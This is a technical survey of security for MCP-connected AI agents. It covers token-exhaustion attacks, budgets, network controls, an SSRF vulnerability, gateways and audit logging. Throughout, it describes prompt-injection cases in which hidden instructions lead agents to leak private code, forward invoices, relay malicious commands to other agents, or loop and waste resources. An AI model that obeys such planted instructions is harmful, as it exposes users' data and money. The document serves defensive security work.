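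A reviewer who tests the tool on a quiet system will therefore find nothing wrong. Five tool scanners flagged none of 22 such tools, and one research detector flagged 1. Another, developed by Shi and colleagues, flagged 3. It looks for mismatches between a tool's description and its code, so it can't be expected to catch tools that are described accurately.

Across four models and selected tasks from five business benchmarks, the average increase was 10.3-fold, using a geometric mean to give extreme values less weight. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged about 4-fold on these tasks but had the largest increase in the study on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, where its requests rose 94-fold, from 29 to about 2,700. Every attacked run passed the checks for the original task, but those checks did not cover the added request about the directory.

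These averages are probably too high for a typical task. The researchers chose the cases, and many conditions had only one to three runs. For three of the five business benchmarks, they compared the longest attacked run with the median normal run. They also simulated the status updates, and a real directory might reach a final status within minutes. The pattern in the controls does seem solid. The agent reached the limit only when the request was altered and the status stayed pending until the run ended.

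An administrator acting in good faith could write the same request, connect a legitimate status tool and run up the same bill on a busy day, so the provider can't solve this problem by looking for malice.

### Comparing the increases

The studies count different things, so a larger number doesn't mean a more expensive attack.

| Study | What the attacker controls | What the study counts | Increase | Was the task still done? |
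|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | A tool server | Output tokens | 66 to 658 times | In most runs |
| Xu and colleagues | Text the agent reads | Steps | 3.57 times on average, 25 at most | Not measured |
| Yu and colleagues | A customer's request and an extra tool | Mostly tool calls or requests | 10.3 times on average in business tasks, 94 at most | Yes, by the original checks |
| Luo and colleagues | Requests to the agent | Memory and disk | Until the agent stops responding | No |

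Prompt caching can reduce how much an attack adds to the bill. In one comparison, OverServe increased the total of input and output tokens 8.7 times. When the researchers counted the shared context only once, the estimated increase was 1.62 times. Caching discounts vary, but the actual increase in cost would probably lie between these two figures.

Yu and colleagues also compared their attack, OverServe, with LoopTrap on two tasks. Both attacks reached a tenfold increase in one setting, where the 40-turn limit made a higher result unlikely. Source code reviewers rejected the LoopTrap tools and accepted the OverServe ones. However, the comparison favours OverServe because the researchers used a simplified LoopTrap with a fixed strategy and put it in a tool. The original LoopTrap writes its text for each task and can place it on an ordinary web page, where no tool reviewer would see it.

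### Attacks outside experiments

None of these studies reports such an attack on a live service. Zhou and colleagues deliberately avoided production systems, and the LoopTrap and OverServe tests were also simulated. Xu and colleagues cite a trade article about business agents that got caught in loops and used up thousands of dollars of computation in an afternoon, but they mention no attacker. The incident is therefore evidence only of what a runaway agent can cost.

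The flaws that Luo and colleagues found are closer to practice because they are in software that people use, and developers confirmed several of them, but the researchers ran the agents on their own machines. The absence of reported attacks is only weakly reassuring, because a successful attack on a budget looks like a busy customer or an inefficient agent, and a company that sees a high bill has little reason to call in investigators. For now, accidental loops are probably more common than attacks, and most of the same limits apply to them.

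### Limits, and the honest work they interrupt

Every limit on an agent will sometimes stop a task that somebody wanted. These are the main ones:

| Defence | What triggers it | Legitimate work it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per call | One output, result or call is too large or too slow | Translating a long contract in one piece |
| Total budget per task | All calls together use too much | Sorting five years of mail |
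| Loop detection | The agent repeats itself | Checking every minute whether a software build has finished |
| Deadline | The whole task takes too long | Waiting overnight for a large data export |
| Circuit breaker | A server fails several times in a row | Using an unreliable archive that answers on the fourth try |

Limits per call are easy to set and stop the crudest attacks, such as a single enormous file, but they do little against many moderate steps. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the model could write at most 16,384 tokens at a time, and the attack stayed under that cap by spreading its output over several calls. The agent with a 30-second limit on downloads had the same weakness. A limit on the number of requests can fail because it doesn't restrict the size of each response. In the *ThinkTrap* slides on attacks against model services, Li (2026) warns that one crafted prompt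 can trigger extremely long output even under strict rate limits.

A budget on total usage closes that gap. Zhou and colleagues found that budgets limited the damage but didn't stop the attack, which expanded to use most of what the budget allowed, so the size of the budget matters a great deal. If a task normally needs 260 output tokens, a budget of 10,000 still permits about 38 times as many. A single budget for all tasks has to be large enough for the longest one, which leaves short tasks badly protected.

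Chen and colleagues propose budgets that are tighter and harder to renew. The host divides a task into fixed subtasks and gives each one a single allowance, based on what similar subtasks used in normal runs. Retrying or replanning doesn't bring a new allowance. Otherwise, an attacker who can cause errors could force ten failed attempts at 20,000 tokens each and use up 200,000 tokens. An interrupted subtask may draw on a small recovery reserve, which is shared across the whole task and never refilled.

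The host also checks how many tokens each call could use before sending it. Suppose a subtask has an allowance of 100,000 tokens and has used 82,000. The next call would read 15,000 tokens and could write up to 4,000. That could bring the total to 101,000, so the host refuses the call. A system that counted tokens only after each call could exceed the allowance.

Chen and colleagues report that their design kept total consumption within bounds and preserved performance on normal tasks. The first result follows from the arithmetic, provided that every call goes through the host and the host is sound. The design also requires subtasks that are known in advance and whose completion can be confirmed in the company's own records. It therefore suits a refund or an order much better than an open-ended research question.

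Even a perfectly enforced budget only prevents an attacker from causing a large bill. The attacker can still use up the money and stop the agent before it finishes its task. A host can reduce this problem by saving completed work and asking the owner whether to continue. For a large task, such as sorting five years of mail, the owner can also approve a larger budget at the start, which is better than having to decide when the money runs out, possibly in the middle of the night.

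A simple form of loop detection, a rule against repeating an identical call, would probably have caught the directory case, where 36 of the 40 calls in one set of runs went to the same status tool with no arguments. The rule would have missed the server in *Beyond Max Tokens*, because a counter in the arguments changed with every stage. It would also miss text that sends an agent to ever more sources, since each search looks new. A better sign of trouble is a lack of progress in something the agent doesn't control, such as the state of an order. Xu and colleagues suggest an independent check of progress, but they haven't tested whether it would work against an attacker who knows about it.

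Although waiting is legitimate, having an agent do it is expensive because the model rereads the conversation at every check. The host can instead run the status check in ordinary code, with longer and longer pauses, and call the model again only when the status changes or the time is up. Thirty-six checks would then cost almost nothing. The last row of the OverServe controls suggests also having the tool wait only for the changes present at its first call, so that new changes can't prolong the wait.

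A timeout limits one call, while a deadline covers the whole task. In OverServe's command-line test, three of the four models normally finished in 22 to 30 seconds, but under attack they ran until the 900-second limit stopped them. The deadline worked, but only after the attack had multiplied the running time by roughly 40 to 50, partly because the recorded times included the shutdown delay. A time limit also doesn't reliably limit spending, since a fast model can use many tokens in a minute, while one that is mostly waiting can run overnight at little cost. Retrying after a timeout can also repeat a payment, as in the earlier invoice example.

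A circuit breaker stops sending calls to a failing server for a while, then tries again. It should help against attackers who use repeated errors to keep an agent retrying. It would do nothing against the malicious server in *Beyond Max Tokens* or the status tool in OverServe, because all of their calls succeed. A breaker could instead react to unusual resource use, for example when a tool suddenly needs 20 times its usual number of tokens per completed task. Zhou and colleagues recommend defences like this, which compare current behaviour with normal behaviour. If all users share one breaker, an attacker could trigger it to cut everybody off, so each customer should have a separate one.

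Luo and colleagues found that developers struggle to choose storage limits, because an agent reviewing the literature may really need every paper it downloads. A quota for each user doesn't remove that difficulty, but it prevents one user from taking up everyone else's space. Deleting files when a conversation ends would free up space, but it would inconvenience users who come back the next day.

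For most companies, the best place to start is a total budget for each task, set at a few times the normal cost for that kind of task, along with a daily limit for each customer. Without the daily limit, an attacker could open a hundred tasks and spend a hundred budgets. A provider could also charge for usage, so that customers can't run up costs far beyond a flat fee, but an honest customer whose agent connects to a malicious server would then pay for the wasted calls.

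## What network-level controls can and cannot stop

A company can use network equipment it already owns to cap each customer's requests, block connections, separate machines from one another and record traffic, without changing a host or a server. This is useful to a security team that can't rewrite other people's MCP servers. How effective each control is depends mostly on how much of the traffic it can inspect.

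### Three classes of control

Suppose Priya's assistant calls `send_message` on her company's mail server. Three classes of control could act on the call:

| Class | Examples | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and volume | Firewall, network segmentation, rate limit | At 14:02, Priya's laptop sent 3 KB to `mail.example` |
| Decrypted content | Inspecting proxy, data-loss prevention | The full text of the request, as text |
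| Protocol messages | Protocol-aware gateway | A call to `send_message` with a recipient and a body, the token, and the definition the server gave for that tool |

A firewall can read only the addresses, timing and volume of encrypted traffic. It can count connections and bytes but not calls, because one connection can carry many calls. A limit on requests therefore has to be enforced by something that decrypts the traffic, such as a load balancer in front of the server.

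An inspecting proxy decrypts traffic, reads it and encrypts it again. To allow this, the company installs its own certificate on employees' machines. Data-loss prevention software then searches the text for material that shouldn't leave the company, such as card numbers or documents marked confidential. A gateway also parses the messages, so an administrator can write a rule about `send_message` instead of a pattern of characters.

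Writers disagree about whether gateways belong to the network level, which accounts for part of the dispute over what "the network" can stop. The Model Context Protocol proposal for mirrored headers groups load balancers and proxies as network intermediaries. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns of attacks that "network-layer tools can't see" but wants a gateway to inspect every call, so he evidently doesn't count gateways as network-layer tools. Here, the network level covers the first two classes, and gateways are a separate class because somebody has to write their rules in terms of tools and arguments.

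### Finding servers and fencing them in

A company can't protect servers it doesn't know about. The NSA recommends regularly scanning the company's own network for MCP servers that have no sign-in, run outdated software, were never approved or have unrestricted internet connections. Servers may change ports, so the agency suggests comparing each scan with the previous one. Kale cites a Censys scan from late April 2026 that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet. A scan from outside can't reach a company's internal servers, so the company has to run its own. An internal scan will still miss stdio servers, which don't listen on the network. To find those, the company has to inventory the configuration files on each machine.

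Judging whether a server is malicious is harder than finding it. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) built malicious servers with a generator that combined interchangeable parts, then tested two scanners on them. One scanner, mcp-scan, detected only four servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions. In one category of attack it missed all ten servers, while the other, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, found all ten. A clean result from a single scanner was therefore weak evidence that a server was safe. The test is over a year old, and both scanners have probably changed since.

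Network segmentation limits the damage a malicious or compromised server can do. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that weather tools are in a different zone from health records. An attacker who takes over the weather server then can't connect to the records, regardless of which flaw they exploited. But segmentation can't block a server from the systems it needs to use. Mittwald's MCP server needed access to its customers' control panel, so the attacker who exploited the server could reach the control panel too.

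The NSA recommends limiting outbound connections with a filtering proxy such as Squid, or data-loss prevention software, and a list of permitted addresses and access methods. If a calendar server may contact only the calendar provider, a backdoored dependency can't send stolen keys to the attacker's machine. These limits fail when the attacker can send the data through a permitted destination. In two Invariant Labs demonstrations, the attacks sent private code out through GitHub and message history out through WhatsApp.

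Traffic can also reveal malicious code that can't be found by checking tool definitions. For *ShieldNet* (2026), researchers planted malicious code in tools without changing their interfaces. They then looked for the attacks using only network behaviour, such as name lookups and web requests, and not the tools' inputs, outputs or descriptions. To do this, they had to decrypt the traffic in a controlled setting and force programs such as Claude Desktop off QUIC, a newer transport that can bypass interception. The method also needs access to the server's own connections, which a company doesn't have when somebody else runs the server.

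Request limits at the network edge help against floods, but much less against a few requests that each use a lot of resources. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that the July revision's background tasks let a client start a resource-intensive job with one request and disconnect while the server keeps working. The NSA adds that overload from complex but legitimate tasks can be hard to distinguish from heavy normal use. Edge limits therefore supplement the budgets and quotas for each task and customer.

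### The request forgery flaw

The best recent case for outbound limits is a flaw shared by several large organisations, server-side request forgery. An attacker gets a server to send a request for him, often to an internal system that he can't reach himself. An MCP server is exposed if it contacts an address supplied by an agent without checking where the address leads. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported on 6 October that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each fixed it.

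In Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, the weak point was redirection. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the route an attack could take:

1. An attacker, or an instruction hidden in data the agent reads, supplies a crafted path as a tool argument.
2. The toolbox applies its basic checks to the path and sends the request to the expected service.
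3. The path makes that service answer with a redirect to a different address.
4. The toolbox follows the redirect without checking the new address, which may belong to an internal system.

The flaw affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and Google rates it 8.0 out of 10. In JPMorgan's simpler case, its documentation server had two tools for fetching content, but only one checked the domain against a permitted list. The other fetched any address.

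Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who reported all five flaws, predicted in May that teams with no shared code would keep making this mistake. Google's advisory credits him, but the details of the JPMorgan and Weaviate cases come from his own account, as does the claim that five US federal servers still have open findings. He rates the JPMorgan flaw as medium severity, and a related flaw at the security company Rapid7 received a severity score of 2.7. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* also reports request forgery in other software, including Microsoft's MarkItDown. These cases show that the mistake is easy to make, but not how common it is.

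Suppose a server with this flaw needs only one database and one outside partner. Its operator could enforce these outbound rules:

```
allow  db.internal           port 5432
allow  api.partner.example   port 443
deny   everything else
```

A forged request to the payroll system would now fail, however the attacker had phrased the instruction. The firewall acts on the address the connection actually goes to, whereas a check in the server's code can come too early. With DNS rebinding, a name can resolve to a harmless public address when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects. The same researcher's *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) therefore recommends outbound restrictions in the operating system or container, independent of the server's own checks. It also recommends that servers check addresses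 at the moment of connection and ignore redirects by default.

The rules above still let a forged request reach the database and the partner. A server that fetches arbitrary web pages can't be limited to a short list of destinations, but its operator can at least block internal addresses. The flaw also needs to be fixed in the code. Google did this by adding lists of permitted and blocked address ranges and a guard against rebinding. But an operator can set an outbound rule before a fix exists, even for flaws that nobody has found yet.

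Mohiuddin also demonstrated attacks in which one agent passes a malicious instruction to another, which obeys because it trusts internal agents. He calls this protocol pivoting. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) reports that Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers it a form of prompt injection. The French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* explains that such attacks are hard to detect because each protocol secures its own entry point but nobody monitors what passes between protocols. The final request in such an attack comes from a trusted machine over a permitted connection.

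### When a harmful request looks like a normal one

The case for a limit on what network controls can do rests on four premises about a harmful request:

1. It uses a connection that the company allows.
2. It carries a valid credential.
3. It is well formed.
4. It is harmful only because of what the user meant, or because of what the server does with it.

If all four are true, a harmful request can be identical to a harmless one. When a hidden instruction got Priya's assistant to forward an invoice, the call looked the same as if she had asked for it. A control that reads only the request has to allow both or block both. Blocking both may be right if the company decides that agents shouldn't send mail outside the company, but it also blocks the outside emails Priya wants to send.

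The fourth premise also covers faults inside the server. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from an industry group, lists a May 2025 incident at the software company Asana, where a failure to keep customers separate let data cross between organisations and affected up to 1,000 of them. A customer's ordinary request could presumably return another customer's data. Akamai found another internal fault, the SQL injection flaw in the Apache Doris server, while reviewing about 300 official MCP servers.

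The reasoning is valid, but many attacks don't satisfy its premises. A forged request to the payroll system doesn't satisfy the first premise if the operator has limited outbound connections. Requests to an open server don't satisfy the second, and the malformed message that could crash MCP's Python library doesn't satisfy the third. The fourth premise is too narrow, since a request made with a stolen token is harmful because of who sends it. Network equipment can sometimes help with stolen tokens, for example when one arrives from an unfamiliar address.

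A series of requests can also reveal more than any one of them. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent read a private repository and then wrote to a public one. A control that recorded the first call could block the second, but it would also block a developer who was deliberately publishing part of a private project.

### Ten failures and the controls that apply

The table applies all three classes to ten of the failures described earlier. "Can" applies only if the control is configured correctly and the traffic passes through it.

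| Failure | What the traffic shows | Address and volume controls | Inspecting proxy | Gateway | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted issue gets an agent to leak private code | Valid reads and writes through GitHub | Nothing | Can flag known secrets | Can forbid calls on private repositories | GitHub and the user: narrower permissions |
| A malicious program starts as a local stdio server | No protocol messages, perhaps a later connection | Can block that connection | Can read what it sends | Nothing | Host: show the command, sandbox the program |
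| A server rewrites a tool description after approval | New text in the tool list | Nothing | Can flag known phrases | Can compare definitions and withhold the tool | Host or administrator: review the change |
| A server's new code copies users' data | Normal calls, plus a connection from the server | Can block a new destination | Can search the outgoing data | Nothing | Server operator: review and freeze the code |
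| A header names one tool and the body another | Both names | Nothing | Nothing without a special rule | Can compare them and refuse | Server: make the same comparison |
| A server asks for no credential | Requests without a token | Can find the server and limit who reaches it | Can refuse such requests | Can require a sign-in | Server: check every caller |
| A thief uses a stolen token | A valid token, perhaps from a new address | Can refuse unfamiliar addresses | Little more | Can ask the issuer whether the token is still active | Authorization server: short lifetimes, revocation |
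| A client sends its login code to an attacker | A connection to a new address | Can block it, if the company lists its login services | Can recognise the credential | Usually nothing, since sign-in goes around it | Client: check the issuer |
| A retry pays an invoice twice | Two valid payments | Nothing | Nothing | Can refuse a repeated key, if there is one | Server: recognise the key |
| A server stretches a task to waste tokens | Many ordinary calls | Can cap volume | Can cap volume | Can cap calls per tool | Host: budget for the whole task |

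A gateway can help in the four rows where address and volume controls do nothing. A company that buys one still needs its outbound firewall rules, because in three other rows the gateway does nothing and a firewall can at least block a connection. Every row also includes work that network controls can't do. In the last row, the model's provider charges for tokens used over a separate connection, so a gateway between the client and the tool server can count calls but not tokens.

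The stdio row matters because many developers run servers locally, where a company gateway never receives the messages. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, stdio lacks network segmentation and central security controls, but is simple and gives direct access to local tools. A company could require remote servers for sensitive systems, which would bring those calls through its gateway. It could run the remaining local servers in containers, each with its own outbound rules. The coalition recommends stdio for local servers because it removes the risk of DNS rebinding, so moving one to HTTP on the same laptop is a poorer choice.

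### What gateways can do, and what tests have found

The limit described above arguably applies only to equipment simpler than a gateway. A gateway can compare tool definitions with approved ones, enforce rules for each tool and strip keys or card numbers from results before the model receives them.

The July revision made some of these rules much easier to write. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants to allow each customer ten `execute_sql` calls a minute and keep test machines out of one region. A gateway can now enforce both rules by matching the copied headers. Tigera wants finer rules, such as letting a finance team's reporting agent read the ledger but never transfer funds. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of where defences sit, describes MCP-Guard, which inspects messages in three stages. Fixed patterns catch obvious attacks,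 a trained classifier looks for subtler ones, and a language model decides the uncertain cases.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) provides the best experimental support for the objection. It tested several designs on 18 violations and a set of legitimate tasks. The least protected design permitted all 18 violations. A list of access rules, enforced at the gateway and server, blocked all 18 and still let 25 legitimate tasks finish. Rules between the client and the tool can therefore stop much that a firewall would let through.

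A separate experiment in the same study shows a limit of such rules. It kept the caller, data and destination the same but changed how the data travelled. When the data moved through a channel that tracked it, the access rules blocked the write because the destination didn't accept personal data. When the agent read the data and passed it on as an ordinary argument, both the access rules and the other design that had prevented all 18 violations allowed the write. Once text has gone through the model, nothing in the next call records where it came from. A gateway could search the argument for patterns, but it might miss text that the model has translated or summarised.

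*GatewayBench* (2026) compared seven actual gateways on 450 harmless and adversarial tasks, using GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Hierarchical gateways, which organise tools in levels, resisted injected instructions from tools markedly better than flattened ones, which present all tools in one list. The flattened gateways were faster and cheaper with few tools, but their time and token use grew steadily as irrelevant tools were added. The results come from a single run and depended on the model and the software around it, which is a reason to test a gateway with one's own agents before relying on it. They are also little evidence about how well a company's own rules would work.

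The evidence is thinner for defences that detect attacks by inspecting messages. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reviews six published systems and warns that their self-reported results aren't comparable. Only one, MCP Guardian, had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and its developers tested it on a single server. The review also cites one of the few measurements of how mitigations affect honest users. With a full set switched on, false positives rose to 21.6% and task success fell from 93.5% to 78.4%. That is a loss of about one in six otherwise successful tasks, which few companies would accept for everyday work.

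The NSA wrote in May that MCP-aware security proxies "remain limited and are still maturing". It said they may offer partial mitigations and advised caution, especially with sensitive data. The July headers have since made rules about named tools easier to enforce, but they don't help a gateway detect an injected instruction in an email.

A gateway also adds risks. It decrypts everything that passes through it, so an attacker who takes it over may obtain every token and result. Körbächer warns that if a gateway caches a tampered tool definition marked as public, it serves that definition to every client until the cached copy expires. If a gateway drops the response header that specifies which extra permission a client needs, legitimate step-up requests can fail without explanation.

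Tigera says its gateway product evaluates policy on every request and keeps an audit trail whether or not the agent cooperates. Akamai says its platform adds MCP-aware protection to its existing products. No independent test cited here confirms either vendor's claim. On the present evidence, a gateway is a good choice for rules that a company can state in advance, such as which agents may call which tools, but a poor substitute for narrow permissions where the harm depends on what the user wanted.

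### Arguments that end up in headers

The headers that make gateway rules easier can also expose private data. Server developers choose which arguments a client copies, and clients that follow the July revision must copy them. Suppose a clinic's developer marks the patient's name for copying, so that a load balancer can send each request to the right database. A call about a patient called Müller would then include this header:

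```
Mcp-Param-Patient: =?base64?TcO8bGxlcg==?=
```

This is only base64, so anyone can decode it to "Müller". Under the Model Context Protocol, developers should not mark passwords, API keys, tokens or personal data for copying.

Encryption covers headers as well as the body, so a stranger on the same wireless network still can't read the header. But every component that decrypts the traffic along the way can. Zavodchik and colleagues point out that these components include load balancers, proxies and logging systems. The clinic may protect its patient database carefully but still keep the same names for months in a load balancer's log, where far more employees can read them.

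The advice against marking sensitive arguments is only a recommendation, so a correctly written marking on a password field is valid, and clients are required to reject only malformed ones. The client's user has probably never seen the tool's schema. Körbächer therefore recommends that platform and security teams review every marking a server team publishes. A gateway could also refuse tools that mark arguments named `password`, `patient` or similar. This would miss badly named arguments, but it takes little effort. The clinic's developer could avoid the problem by marking a region or department instead, which is usually enough for routing.

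### Records an investigator would need

Suppose Priya's company learns that an invoice went to a stranger. The firewall has one relevant entry:

```
14:02:03  priya-laptop -> mail.example:443  3 KB
```

An investigator can conclude that the laptop contacted the mail server, but it did that hundreds of times that day. The entry contains no tool name or recipient, and nothing about why the message went out. Even a full decrypted copy of the request would leave open whether Priya asked for it. Reconstructing the call takes records from several components:

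```
trace 7c1e
14:01:50  host     Priya: "Summarise my inbox"
14:01:55  host     model read message 4471
14:02:03  host     model proposed send_message, to=stranger@example.net
14:02:03  host     no prompt shown: "always allow" set on 3 March
14:02:03  gateway  call allowed, definition hash matches
14:02:04  server   token: priya, scope mail.send
14:02:04  server   message sent, result hash 51be
```

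The host's entries are the most important here because they show that Priya asked for a summary, that the model had just read message 4471, and that an old setting let the call through. The investigator would open message 4471 next. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that the host, client and server each record which tools the agent chose, with which arguments and in response to which prompt. It also suggests collecting records in one place with a gateway, which avoids adding the same function to every component. But a gateway can't supply the first four lines of this log unless the host sends them.

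The NSA asks for logs to record the exact parameters of each call, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. An investigator can later use the hash to confirm that a saved result is the one the server returned, without the log having to store the result. The authorization server should keep its own record of what Priya consented to, when it issued her token and whether anyone revoked it.

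A trace identifier, a standard label that each component can copy into its log, can link these entries. The July revision standardizes the names of the fields in a request's `_meta` that carry this identifier. Körbächer explains that a single trace can then follow a call from the host through the gateway and the server to the services behind it. But the client writes `_meta`, so a dishonest client could reuse or invent an identifier. The gateway should therefore also record its own number for each request, along with the identity it has verified.

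The client identity in a token may still not distinguish one agent from another. Tigera notes that the token identifies the host application, so 200 agents behind one host share one client identity. The host has to add which agent made the call and on whose behalf.

Companies can't count on the protocol to provide logs. The NSA reports that many implementations keep minimal logs or none, and Tigera points out that the July authorization changes don't require a record of any decision. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the release candidate also proposed phasing out MCP's own log messages in favour of OpenTelemetry, a general standard for such records, or a program's ordinary error output. A stdio server's error output stays on the user's machine unless somebody collects it.

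A defence can also block an attack without logging it properly. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, one design refused to return protected content to a caller with a revoked handle but didn't log the attempt adequately, so a security team would have had little chance of noticing it.

Detailed logs are sensitive because they contain users' requests, tool arguments and possibly handles that still work. A company should remove tokens before storing the logs, restrict who can read them, and send copies to a system that the logged servers can't alter. Without those copies, an attacker who takes over the mail server could delete the last two lines of the record.
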